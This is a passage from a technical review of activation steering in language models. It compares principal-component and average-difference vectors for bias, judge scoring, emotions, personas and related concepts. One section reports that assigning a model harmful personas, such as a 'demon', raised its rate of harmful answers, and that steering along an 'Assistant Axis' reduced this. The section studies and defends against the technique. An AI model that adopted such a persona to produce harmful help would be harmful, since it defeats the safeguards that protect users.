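The weighted vector gave the lower score in six of the eight models, but the two methods used the same layer only in Qwen-1.8B and Granite. In Qwen-1.8B both methods scored 0.14, and in Granite the scores were 0.27 and 0.24. Much of the weighted vector's advantage in the other models may therefore come from the choice of layer.

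The bias score also counts some correct answers as bias. Half of the dataset kept words that define a person's gender, and the prompts included questions such as "What is the gender mentioned in the following?" If the sentence is about a woman, a large gap in favour of female words is the right answer. A score near zero means the model has stopped distinguishing female from male, even in sentences that state the gender. Cyberey and colleagues define bias broadly, as any difference in predictions that comes from the model's concepts of femininity and masculinity, and note that such bias may or may not be harmful.

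Their tests on other tasks are more informative about stereotypes. In one, Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The vector's direction transferred to this task, since projections onto it had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for female or male pronouns. But most projections were above zero, even for sentences where the model preferred "he", so zero was no longer the neutral point and projecting out the vector corrected those sentences too little. Increasing the strength by half didn't help. First subtracting the average activation, computed on a third of the new task's sentences, did help because it moved the zero point to the middle of the new data.

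In the other task, the prompt asked what a person with a given first name did for a living in a particular industry. Before steering, the job titles that differed most between feminine and masculine names included "software engineer" in technology and "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. A similar steering correction reduced the differences for most of the top job titles. No word in these prompts stated a gender, so this result is better evidence of a reduced stereotype than the scores in the table.

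### Whether the bias is still there

An older objection to any method that removes a gender direction is that it hides the bias without removing it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued this in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender component from occupation words in a word embedding. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female words. Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most gender-biased words in the original embedding into two clusters, using only the edited vectors. The clusters matched the words' original male or female bias 92.5% of the time. A classifier trained on edited vectors recovered the original bias of other words with 89% accuracy.

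The objection applies even more strongly to adding a fixed vector. If two texts have activations h and k, steering changes them to h + αv and k + αv. The difference is still h − k, so whatever distinguished the texts at that layer still does. Projecting out a vector does remove one direction, but the same information may be available along others, as Zou and colleagues found for pleasantness.

However, other programs take word embeddings as input, and any of them can pick up the bias that remains, whereas a steered model produces text that researchers can test directly. If steering makes the model give men and women more similar job titles, that improvement is real for those prompts, even if a classifier can still find the stereotype in the activations. Gonen and Goldberg's argument therefore counts against the claim that steering removes bias from a model, but it is compatible with steering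 reducing biased output. It also gives a reason to expect the bias to reappear on tasks where the model uses the remaining gender information, which a single benchmark could easily miss.

### Principal components compared with averages

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on bias and measured what else changed. They measured implicit bias with BBQ and explicit bias with ToxiGen, in which a model agrees or disagrees with toxic statements about social groups. The other tests covered harmful requests, hallucination, reasoning, sycophancy, political views and several more properties.

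The last three columns of the table give the improvement in bias divided by the typical size of the changes in everything else, so a higher figure means smaller side effects for the same benefit. The models are Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | Vector | How they applied it | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Average difference | Projected out at all layers | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
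| ACE | Average difference | Projected out at one layer, then set to the level of the negative examples | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | Average difference, from two-option questions | Added at one layer | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | First principal component of the activations | Added at one layer | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT | First principal component of differences between random pairs | Added at several layers | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

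The size of the side effects can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that steering made bias worse. LAT, the method closest to that of Zou and colleagues, had the best ratio in two models, but its absolute effect on bias was small. For example, a method that improves bias by 2 points and changes other scores by 0.25 gets a ratio of 8, while one that improves bias by 15 points and changes other scores by 3 gets a ratio of 5. DIM and ACE improved bias the most, but no method improved it by as much as 20%. Siu and colleagues think the models' good scores before steering left little room for improvement.

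DIM and ACE compute their vectors from average differences and project them out, whereas the two principal-component methods add theirs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that average differences give better directions than principal components. Siu and colleagues scaled every vector to length one and tried only whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. Adding vectors this short may have little effect in a model with long activations, a limit that doesn't apply to projecting out.

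CAA and PCA are more closely matched, since both add a vector of the same length at one layer, but they still differ in the format of their examples and in which tokens they steer. PCA has the better ratio in Gemma and Qwen, and CAA has the better ratio in Llama. The results therefore don't favour either the principal component or the average difference for steering bias, whereas the average difference did better in every comparison in Im and Li's tests on other behaviours.

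Steering against bias also changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen, but scores on reasoning tests stayed within 2% whichever property Siu and colleagues steered. By default, they rejected any steering setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

Conditional steering changes the activations only when an input resembles the intended targets. It reduced side effects on other properties but worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold for steering. In Qwen, steering sometimes improved implicit bias but worsened explicit bias.

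Steering a different behaviour can also change a model's measured bias. Steering against hallucination, which has nothing to do with social groups, produced large swings in BBQ scores. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes this kind of spillover to behaviours sharing the same few directions in a model's activations. If so, a better estimate of the bias direction wouldn't fully solve the problem, because that direction would still overlap with those for other behaviours.

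### Suppressing the wrong outputs

Siu and colleagues looked for side effects on other tests, but side effects can also go unnoticed within a bias test. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2025) compared steering in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, with steering in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference was not visible in the overall scores.

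Suppose a model gives 45% stereotyped answers, 35% counter-stereotyped answers and 20% unrelated to the question, and steering changes these figures to 45%, 50% and 5%. The share of counter-stereotyped answers rises by 15 points, so a score based on it would improve clearly, even though the model gives stereotyped answers as often as before.

Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours and makes steering less precise. If they are right, the problem lies in the model, so it should affect concept vectors computed from averages as well as those computed from principal components.

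The objection applies to the other studies, because Siddique and colleagues, Cyberey and colleagues, and Siu and colleagues all tested fine-tuned chat or instruction models. BBQ is less prone to the problem than free writing, since every question lists three answers. But a model can still give an unlisted answer, which BBQ accuracy counts as an error. If steering mainly reduced such replies, accuracy would rise without any change in stereotyping. This could matter most for Mistral, which had the lowest accuracy before steering and gained the most. Counting stereotyped, counter-stereotyped, "unknown" and invalid answers separately would show whether this happened.

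### Biased AI judges

"Bias" can also mean unfair scoring by a language model that grades other models' answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score answers from 1 to 10 and change their scores in response to irrelevant cues. These cues included a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful and a label attributing the answer to GPT-2, an old and weak model. Only one of the seven kinds of bias they studied concerned the social identity of the answer's author, and its negative example was "an extremist", so the findings provide little evidence about stereotypes of race or gender.

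For Llama-3.1-8B, the note about reviewers lowered scores by an average of 1.56 points, while an unfavourable change of tone lowered them by only 0.07. Xu and colleagues then took the cases where a cue had shifted the score by about two points or more in the expected direction, and subtracted the activation for each original answer from the activation for the same answer with the cue. For the five kinds of bias they report, the first principal component explained 39–47% of the variation in these differences, the first three explained 71–79%, and the first five explained at least 83% in every case. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the variation is concentrated in very few directions.

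Xu and colleagues subtracted the mean difference before running PCA, so these percentages leave it out. A single vector could capture most of the mean difference even though the first component explains less than half of the remaining variation. Across three kinds of bias, the principal component they considered for steering had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the mean difference, so the two methods gave nearly the same direction.

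Xu and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the scores by subtracting vectors from the activations of answers that had lost points because of a cue. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the biased and original scores that each method closed. The geometric median is a kind of average that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. The classifier vector is the direction that best separates original answers from strongly affected ones. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms.

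| Cue | First principal component | Geometric median | Classifier | Rewriting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the answer's sources | 56 | 49 | 62 | 11 |
| Negative verdict from reviewers | 61 | 47 | 56 | 9 |
| Unfavourable remark about revision | 48 | 41 | 52 | 15 |

The principal component closed more of the gap than the geometric median for all three cues, and more than the classifier for one. When Xu and colleagues computed the vectors on four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest, the best method still closed 45–54% of the gap. Random vectors of the same length affected scores far less than the bias vectors. A vector for a different cue had an intermediate effect, so the biases partly overlap.

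All the answers in this test had already lost points because of a cue, but in normal use a judge would also see answers without one. Adding the vectors to such answers lowered their scores, so subtracting the vectors from every answer would probably make some scores too high. Steering would correct the judge fairly only if something else first identified the affected answers, or if the size of the correction depended on the activation.

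### What a lower bias score measures

About half the questions in BBQ don't contain enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The other half add the missing information, so the correct answer is a person or group. The first version of Siddique and colleagues' paper reports only the combined accuracy over both halves. The table shows two hypothetical ways steering could raise that figure from 54% to 69%, about the same as the ensemble's effect on Mistral.

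| | Too little information | Enough information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40% | 68% | 54% |
| Steering reduces stereotyped guesses | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Steering makes the model hesitant | 90% | 48% | 69% |

In the last row, the steered model often refuses to name someone even when the text identifies the person. MMLU may not reveal this because its questions don't normally offer "unknown" as an answer. In Li and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model did become more hesitant, but its preference for stereotypes also fell among the gender questions it still answered, so hesitancy can explain part of an improvement but not all of it.

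*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes efficacy, which means that steering changes the target property, from specificity, which means that it changes only that property. A lower bias score is evidence of efficacy on one kind of question, with one model and one steering strength. If a random vector of the same length doesn't lower the score, the result also shows that the concept vector's direction matters. But the score alone can't show that the model still uses gender when it is relevant, that it will treat people more fairly in a task with a different format, or that the activations no longer encode the stereotype.

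## Why broad properties dominate the leading components

Words for similar things tend to appear near one another in text. Nava and Wyart prove that, under simple assumptions, this tendency is enough to make the leading principal components of word vectors separate large categories, such as plants and animals, before smaller ones, such as birds and fish. This helps explain why principal component analysis finds broad properties so easily. But the proof concerns vectors for many different words, whereas a steering vector usually comes from differences between matched texts, so the proof explains less about steering.

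### The ordering theorem

The theory uses WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general ones. For example, "owl" is linked to "bird", "bird" to "animal" and "animal" to "organism". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Bird" and "fish" are two links apart, through "animal", while "bird" and "tree" are four apart, through "animal", "organism" and "plant".

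For each pair of words i and j, Nava and Wyart compare how often the two appear near each other, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

score = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The score is 0 when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. In word embeddings such as word2vec, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates their score, so the scores determine the principal components.

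The theorem assumes that the score is positive, depends only on the distance between the words, and falls as that distance grows. It also assumes a regular tree, in which all branches at the same level have the same shape. Each component then either depends only on a word's level in the tree or contrasts the branches below a single branching point. The strongest contrast at a higher branching point always has at least as much variance as the strongest contrast at a lower one, so plants versus animals can't come after birds versus fish. This applies only to the strongest contrast at each point. A high branching point also has weaker ones, which can come after much finer splits.

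### A four-word example

Nava and Wyart fitted the curve 1.967e^(−1.235 × distance) to scores from English Wikipedia. The curve gives a score of 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for words two links apart (which appear together about 18% more often than by chance) and 0.014 for words four links apart (about 1.4% more often).

Applying this curve to "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" gives four components. The table shows the sign of each word's position on each component. A component's eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along it.

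| Component | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all words | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| Plant versus animal | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| Flower versus tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird versus fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

The plant–animal split puts "bird" and "fish" on the same side, so their score adds to its variance. The calculation is 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105, where the last term subtracts the scores with the two words on the other side. The bird–fish split puts them on opposite sides, so their score is subtracted, giving 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. Ordinary principal component analysis centres the vectors first, which removes the component shared by all words. The plant–animal split then comes first with 37% of the variance, but each of the finer splits has 32%.

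This modest lead depends on which words are in the set. Adding the words "plant" and "animal" raises the eigenvalue of the plant–animal split to 2.71 and leaves the finer splits at 1.80. With 20 plants and 20 animals, each two links from the others in its group, the plant–animal split has an eigenvalue of 4.85. Its lead is much clearer, but the split explains only about 7% of the variance, because 38 finer contrasts share the rest.

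Real text also departs from the curve. The flower–tree and bird–fish splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of the two fits equally well, and small departures determine which mixture the analysis returns. Larger departures can change the order of the components. Birds perch in trees, so "bird" and "tree" may appear together more often than their distance in WordNet suggests. If their score were 0.5 instead of 0.014, the first component after centring would put "tree" and "bird" on one side and "flower" and "fish" on the other. A score of 0.5 isn't extreme, since the curve gives 0.57 for a word and its immediate category, such as "bird" and "animal".

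### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors for 11,735 nouns directly from the Wikipedia scores, so this test mainly checks whether real scores follow distance in WordNet closely enough for the theorem to apply. For a more independent test, they used the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The model learned these vectors during its own training and uses them to turn its final activation into a probability for each token.

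One test used trees of 15 words, with two branches at every branching point. Only 21 starting categories, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough suitable words below them, and each supplied up to 5,000 trees. The test measured how much the first k components of each tree overlapped with the first k that the theory predicts. For both kinds of vector, the overlap was well above its level after the words were shuffled. A second test used trees of seven words, which 144 categories could supply, and for most of these categories the overlap was again higher than in shuffled versions of the same trees.

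These tests compare whole groups of components because noise can mix the individual ones. They support the order from coarse to fine distinctions, but they don't show that any single component separates one specific pair, such as birds and fish.

The match was much weaker, though still above the shuffled baselines, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are the kind of activations that steering changes. Nava and Wyart also recorded these activations from isolated words such as "Animal", whereas activations from running text would vary in many other ways.

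### Which distinctions a model learns first

A language model learns by predicting the next token, not by counting which words appear near each other. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analysed a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They centred each column and split the table into patterns by singular value decomposition, which here amounts to a principal component analysis of the words. A pattern's singular value is proportional to the square root of the variance it explains.

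In a small dataset of sentences in the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the first pattern separated plants such as "apple" from animals such as "dog", and the second separated mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, in a simplified form of training that minimises squared error, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value. A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences with the usual objective behaved similarly, distinguishing animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and learning narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

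A distinction can also have a large singular value simply because it occurs often, even if it doesn't mark a broad category. In another experiment, with no hierarchy of meaning, the model learned to separate two classes that appeared in many contexts before it learned to separate two that appeared in one context each.

Individual patterns often had no clear meaning in samples from children's stories and Wikipedia. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found recognisable groups of words, such as past-tense verbs, only by combining words' positions on the first five to seven patterns. Their theory assumes that a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens in its vocabulary, but Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The analysis makes it plausible that next-token prediction favours broad distinctions, but doesn't prove it for large models.

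### Emotions

Two studies from 2026 involving Anthropic researchers analysed whole families of concept vectors in large models. The first, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues), computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, across 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also projected out the leading principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text, to remove variation unrelated to emotion.

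The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this component correlated at 0.81 with valence, or pleasantness. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with arousal, or intensity.

Fear, sadness and anger all fall on the negative side of the first component, so that component alone can't reliably distinguish them. The full vectors can. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, sadness and grief fell into one and anger and hostility into another.

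Adding an individual emotion vector also steered the model to produce text that matched the emotion, even though the vector wasn't a leading component. In another test, the model chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference rating by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These ratings probably depend mainly on valence, though, so they are weak evidence of whether steering can separate sadness from fear.

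Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, also found the valence component in all six versions of Gemma 2 tested. It explained 27–32% of the variance and correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.78. Vectors built from the models' token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, already correlated with valence at about 0.5, which fits the idea that much of the structure comes from word statistics. The first component's share of the variance fell from 31.6% in the smallest base model to 26.7% in the largest, but its correlation with valence stayed about the same.

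Arousal is less stable. In Hollowell's models, its correlation with the second component ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that in two other models this correlation reached 0.45 when a Gemma model wrote the stories but stayed below 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. The first component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in one of these models and 0.83 in the other. Much of the variation also lies beyond the leading components. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the first three components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance in the largest Gemma 2 base model, leaving 48% to the remaining components.

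### Personas

The second study, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), examined the characters a model can play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to adopt 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activation over each role's answers to 240 questions. They computed separate vectors for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. It took only 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

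The first component ran from fanciful characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble a chatbot's usual behaviour, such as reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in a very similar order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation lay close to one end of this component but well away from both ends of the next nine.

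Later components were harder to interpret and varied more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, while in Gemma it ran roughly from informal to systematic roles. In a separate analysis of 240 character traits, "empathetic" was near the same end of the third component as "forgiving" and other warm, approachable traits in both Qwen and Llama. At the opposite end were traits such as "erudite" and "specialized". This component distinguishes approachable characters from scholarly ones but does little to separate empathy from warmth.

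Even a stable first component can miss an important distinction. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, then asked it for help with something harmful. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the usual assistant on the axis, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

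For steering, Lu and colleagues used what they call the Assistant Axis instead of the first component. They computed it by subtracting the average role activation from the model's activation when answering as itself. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. The two worked equally well, but the researchers recommend the Assistant Axis because the first component might represent something else in another model.

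Adding the axis made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention that raises an activation's position on the axis to a threshold only if it falls below it. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

### From components to steering vectors

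These studies find the main differences among many words, emotions or roles, so their results depend on which ones are included. A list of roles with no ghosts, bards or other fanciful characters might have a different first component. Steering with contrast pairs instead subtracts one member of a pair from the other, which removes whatever the two share. This can include the broad category.

In the four-word example, "bird" and "fish" have the same position on the plant–animal component, so the difference between their vectors lies entirely along the bird–fish component, even though that component has less variance in the full set. "Bird" and "tree" are less well matched, and 54% of the squared length of their difference lies along the plant–animal component, with 23% along each of the finer ones.

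Good pairing can therefore make a narrow concept the first component if the shift shared by all the pairs outweighs nuisance variation. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for gender with ten word pairs. Warmth and empathy are hard to separate partly because they are close together in a taxonomy, but also because it is hard to write pairs that differ in only one of them.

The theory applies more directly when researchers take components from a pool of ordinary activations. Chia and colleagues did this for harmful traits, and in Llama they needed at least 64 components to see any increase in those traits. Lu and colleagues' results suggest why a specific trait might need so many. On 18,777 ordinary chatbot answers, all the persona components together explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably relates to content and syntax.

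A clear direction in the activations also doesn't guarantee control over the output. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested this for hierarchies in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They trained linear maps to find directions for categories, such as "part of France", and used them to identify an item's category and to change it. For example, they subtracted the France direction from the activation for "Paris", added the Germany direction, and checked whether the model now assigned Germany a higher probability than France.

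The table shows two of the tested domains. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of items whose category was identified correctly, and the second is the percentage for which steering made the new category more likely than the old one.

| Model | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 / 65 | 69 / 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 / 53 | 53 / 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81 / 35 | 62 / 19 |
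| Qwen3 14B | 80 / 12 | 58 / 12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified 80% of the organisms' categories, but steering with them changed only 12%. How a hierarchy is organised in the activations therefore isn't enough to predict how well steering will work. The method of finding the direction matters too. Across five domains in Llama 3.1 8B, the trained maps changed the category in 56% of cases, compared with 16% for directions found by averaging the activations of each category's members.

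### Whether the explanation covers bias

Some social distinctions are broad properties. Gender, for example, affects pronouns, names, family terms and many words for occupations. If a large share of the vocabulary tends to appear near either "he" or "she", the statistics of the two groups will differ consistently. A principal component analysis of many such words could then find gender in an early component, for much the same reason that it finds plants and animals.

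But the theorem doesn't predict this. It concerns categories in WordNet, where "nurse" and "mechanic" are both occupations and the distance between them doesn't depend on stereotypes. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than its position in WordNet suggests, the theory treats the excess as random fluctuation. To explain stereotypes as well, the theory would need a model of word statistics that includes social associations in addition to categories.

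The link is weaker still for the vectors that Siddique and colleagues tested on BBQ, because those vectors came from opposite instructions, such as to be "inclusive" or "bigoted". Strong instructions repeated across many pairs can produce a large shared shift even when the property is not a major source of variation in ordinary text. The vectors' success could mean that broad properties are easier to steer, but it could equally result from strong, well-matched contrasts. A fairer test would compare bias with a narrower property, using pairs that are equally well matched and produce equally large shifts in activation. If bias were still easier to steer, the cause would have to be something other than how easily principal component analysis finds the direction.

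## Where fine distinctions are lost

Steering can miss a fine distinction when the first principal component points in the wrong direction, when two concepts have almost the same direction, or when the target needs knowledge or wording that a fixed vector doesn't supply. Switching to an average difference may correct a wrong direction, but it can't separate concepts that have almost the same direction or supply missing knowledge. Several of the clearest failures come from studies that steered only with average differences or trained classifiers, so principal component analysis can't have caused them.

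### When the component points the wrong way

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each model. The concepts came from automatically written labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of candidate features. Many of the concepts are narrow, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* rejected the list as too specific for its own tests, giving "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example.

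Each concept had 72 training texts that contained it and 72 that didn't. The detection score is the probability that a new text with the concept scores higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors in the table to length one, which avoids the unequal vector lengths in Im and Li's tests. They tried 14 strengths for each concept, using five instructions to choose the strength and five others to test it.

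| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained by optimisation | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two principal-component methods did much worse than the average difference at detection and about half as well at steering, but neither used matched pairs. For the second, Wu and colleagues took the activations of every token in the texts that contained the concept, subtracted their average and found the first component. The subtraction removes whatever those tokens have in common, including the concept. It doesn't fully explain the poor results, though, because adding the texts without the concept, which makes the concept part of the variation again, made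 no significant difference. The tokens evidently varied much more in other ways.

The other method paired tokens at random, so many pairs contained no contrast in the concept. The texts were also poorly matched, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the ones with the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote the ones without it, in answer to different instructions. Any vector computed from both groups may therefore partly represent which model wrote the text. *AXBENCH* is good evidence that principal components fail on loosely matched data, but it doesn't test them on minimal pairs.

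In its results, the gap in steering score between the weaker principal-component method and prompting is 0.79. Using the average difference closes 17% of that gap, and using the trained vector closes another 39%. All three methods use a single fixed vector, so more than half of the gap comes from choosing a poor direction. The remaining 44% might be a limit of fixed vectors, or only of this way of training them. Most of that remainder comes from the larger model. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained vector scored 0.633 and prompting 0.698, but at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B the scores were 0.630 and 1.075.

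The classifier was almost as good as the average difference at detecting concepts but worse than either principal-component method at steering, so good detection again didn't lead to good steering.

The first principal component can miss a distinction even when the examples are better matched. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (AAAI-26), Hu, Yang and colleagues wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics and tested vectors for telling them apart in eight models. At the best layers, the first principal component was right only 50–54% of the time in four of the models, where guessing would give about 50%, while the average difference was right 64–89% of the time. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the component reached 84% and the average difference 92%. Hu and colleagues say they computed the component from the pooled activations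 of both sides, so variation between topics may have outweighed the political difference in the models where the component failed.

### When concepts share a direction

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. Ratings on different scales were strongly correlated, and three dimensions account for most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). If language models organise these scales in the same way, steering with a vector for one scale will also change the others.

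In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for this overlap in the token embeddings of Gemma-3 models. They computed a vector for each of 28 scales by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms, then measured how far each of 301 words lay along each vector. Three principal components accounted for 40–55% of the variation in these measurements. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the analysis with 32 scales and 360 words, using activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, where researchers usually steer. This time, three components accounted for more than 70% of the variation.

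These percentages depend partly on which words are in the list. If it contains many pleasant, soft things and few pleasant, hard ones, measurements of pleasantness and softness will be correlated even if the two vectors are perpendicular. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore also analysed the 32 vectors themselves. If all of them were perpendicular, any three components would explain about 9% of the variance. The first three explained more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

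These two studies computed their vectors as average differences and used principal component analysis only to describe them, so the component method didn't cause the overlap. The overlap affects steering because if two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation four units along one also moves it two units along the other.

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether this affects a model's answers. For example, they asked models whether they associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and steered only the tokens of "piano" towards a concept such as "beautiful". The change was a third of the activation's length. Because they didn't steer the final token, the vector couldn't simply make one of the answer words more likely wherever it was added. Across all pairs of scales, spillover from one scale to the other grew with the cosine similarity between their vectors.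 Kozlowski and colleagues found the same when they changed the token embeddings. Spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but so was the effect on the target scale, so the larger model may just be harder to steer.

Some of this overlap seems to come from the concepts' meanings rather than from an error in the model. In both studies, the similarities between vectors matched the correlations between people's ratings in a survey of 1,750 Americans. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening is known to reduce spillover, but it lowered the average correlation between the models' measurements and people's ratings by about 20%.

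#### Warmth and empathy

The overlap is far greater between closely related concepts. *From Stories to Features* (October 2026) describes average-difference vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth versus coldness. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one that had the same setup but expressed the opposite.

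In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the vector for empathy versus indifference. The warmth vector's similarity was 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care, but its median similarity with all the other concepts was only 0.163. The angle between the warmth and empathy vectors is about 19 degrees, so moving an activation three units along the empathy vector moves it about 2.8 units along the warmth vector and only one unit perpendicular to it.

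The two vectors are still different. When the researchers split the stories in half and computed each vector twice, the gap between every concept and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. This precision required a lot of data. With 128 stories per side, drawn without keeping matched pairs together, two vectors for the same concept typically had a similarity of only 0.91–0.93. Two such warmth vectors would differ from each other slightly more than the final warmth vector differs from the final empathy vector. With 250 matched pairs, the similarity rose to about 0.99. A dataset large enough for a broad property may therefore be too small, or too loosely matched, to distinguish similar concepts.

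The choice of opposites also contributes to the overlap. Coldness and indifference are almost as close as warmth and empathy, and both vectors run from an unkind attitude to a kind one. Contrasting warmth directly with empathy would remove what they share, but such pairs are hard to write without adding other differences, as the two replies to a failed exam illustrated.

The full set of 1,036 vectors in Qwen3-8B has a similar structure. The first six components account for 64% of the vectors' squared length, but it takes 46 to reach 90%. The first component is valence, which separates good concepts from bad ones, such as trust from betrayal. A typical concept has about a third of its squared length outside the first six components. Keeping only those six would preserve most of each vector but could discard much of what distinguishes it from its neighbours.

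Steering with these vectors looked successful. On a 0–2 scale like that of *AXBENCH*, the three models averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at their best settings, compared with 0.24 for the average difference in *AXBENCH*. The prompts explain some of this gap. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote neutral prompts on the theme of each concept, so that the answer could naturally go either way, whereas *AXBENCH* tried to bring narrow concepts into answers to unrelated instructions. Some answers would also have expressed the target without steering. More importantly, the judge scored each answer only for its own target, so these scores, like those of Robertson and colleagues, don't reflect spillover.

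#### Political views

Political opinions are a more encouraging case. The left-right axis mixes several questions. Hu and colleagues cite France's National Front, which people usually place on the far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. In one layer of Llama3-8B, statements in favour of free markets, a right-leaning economic view, were close to statements in favour of civil liberty, a left-leaning view.

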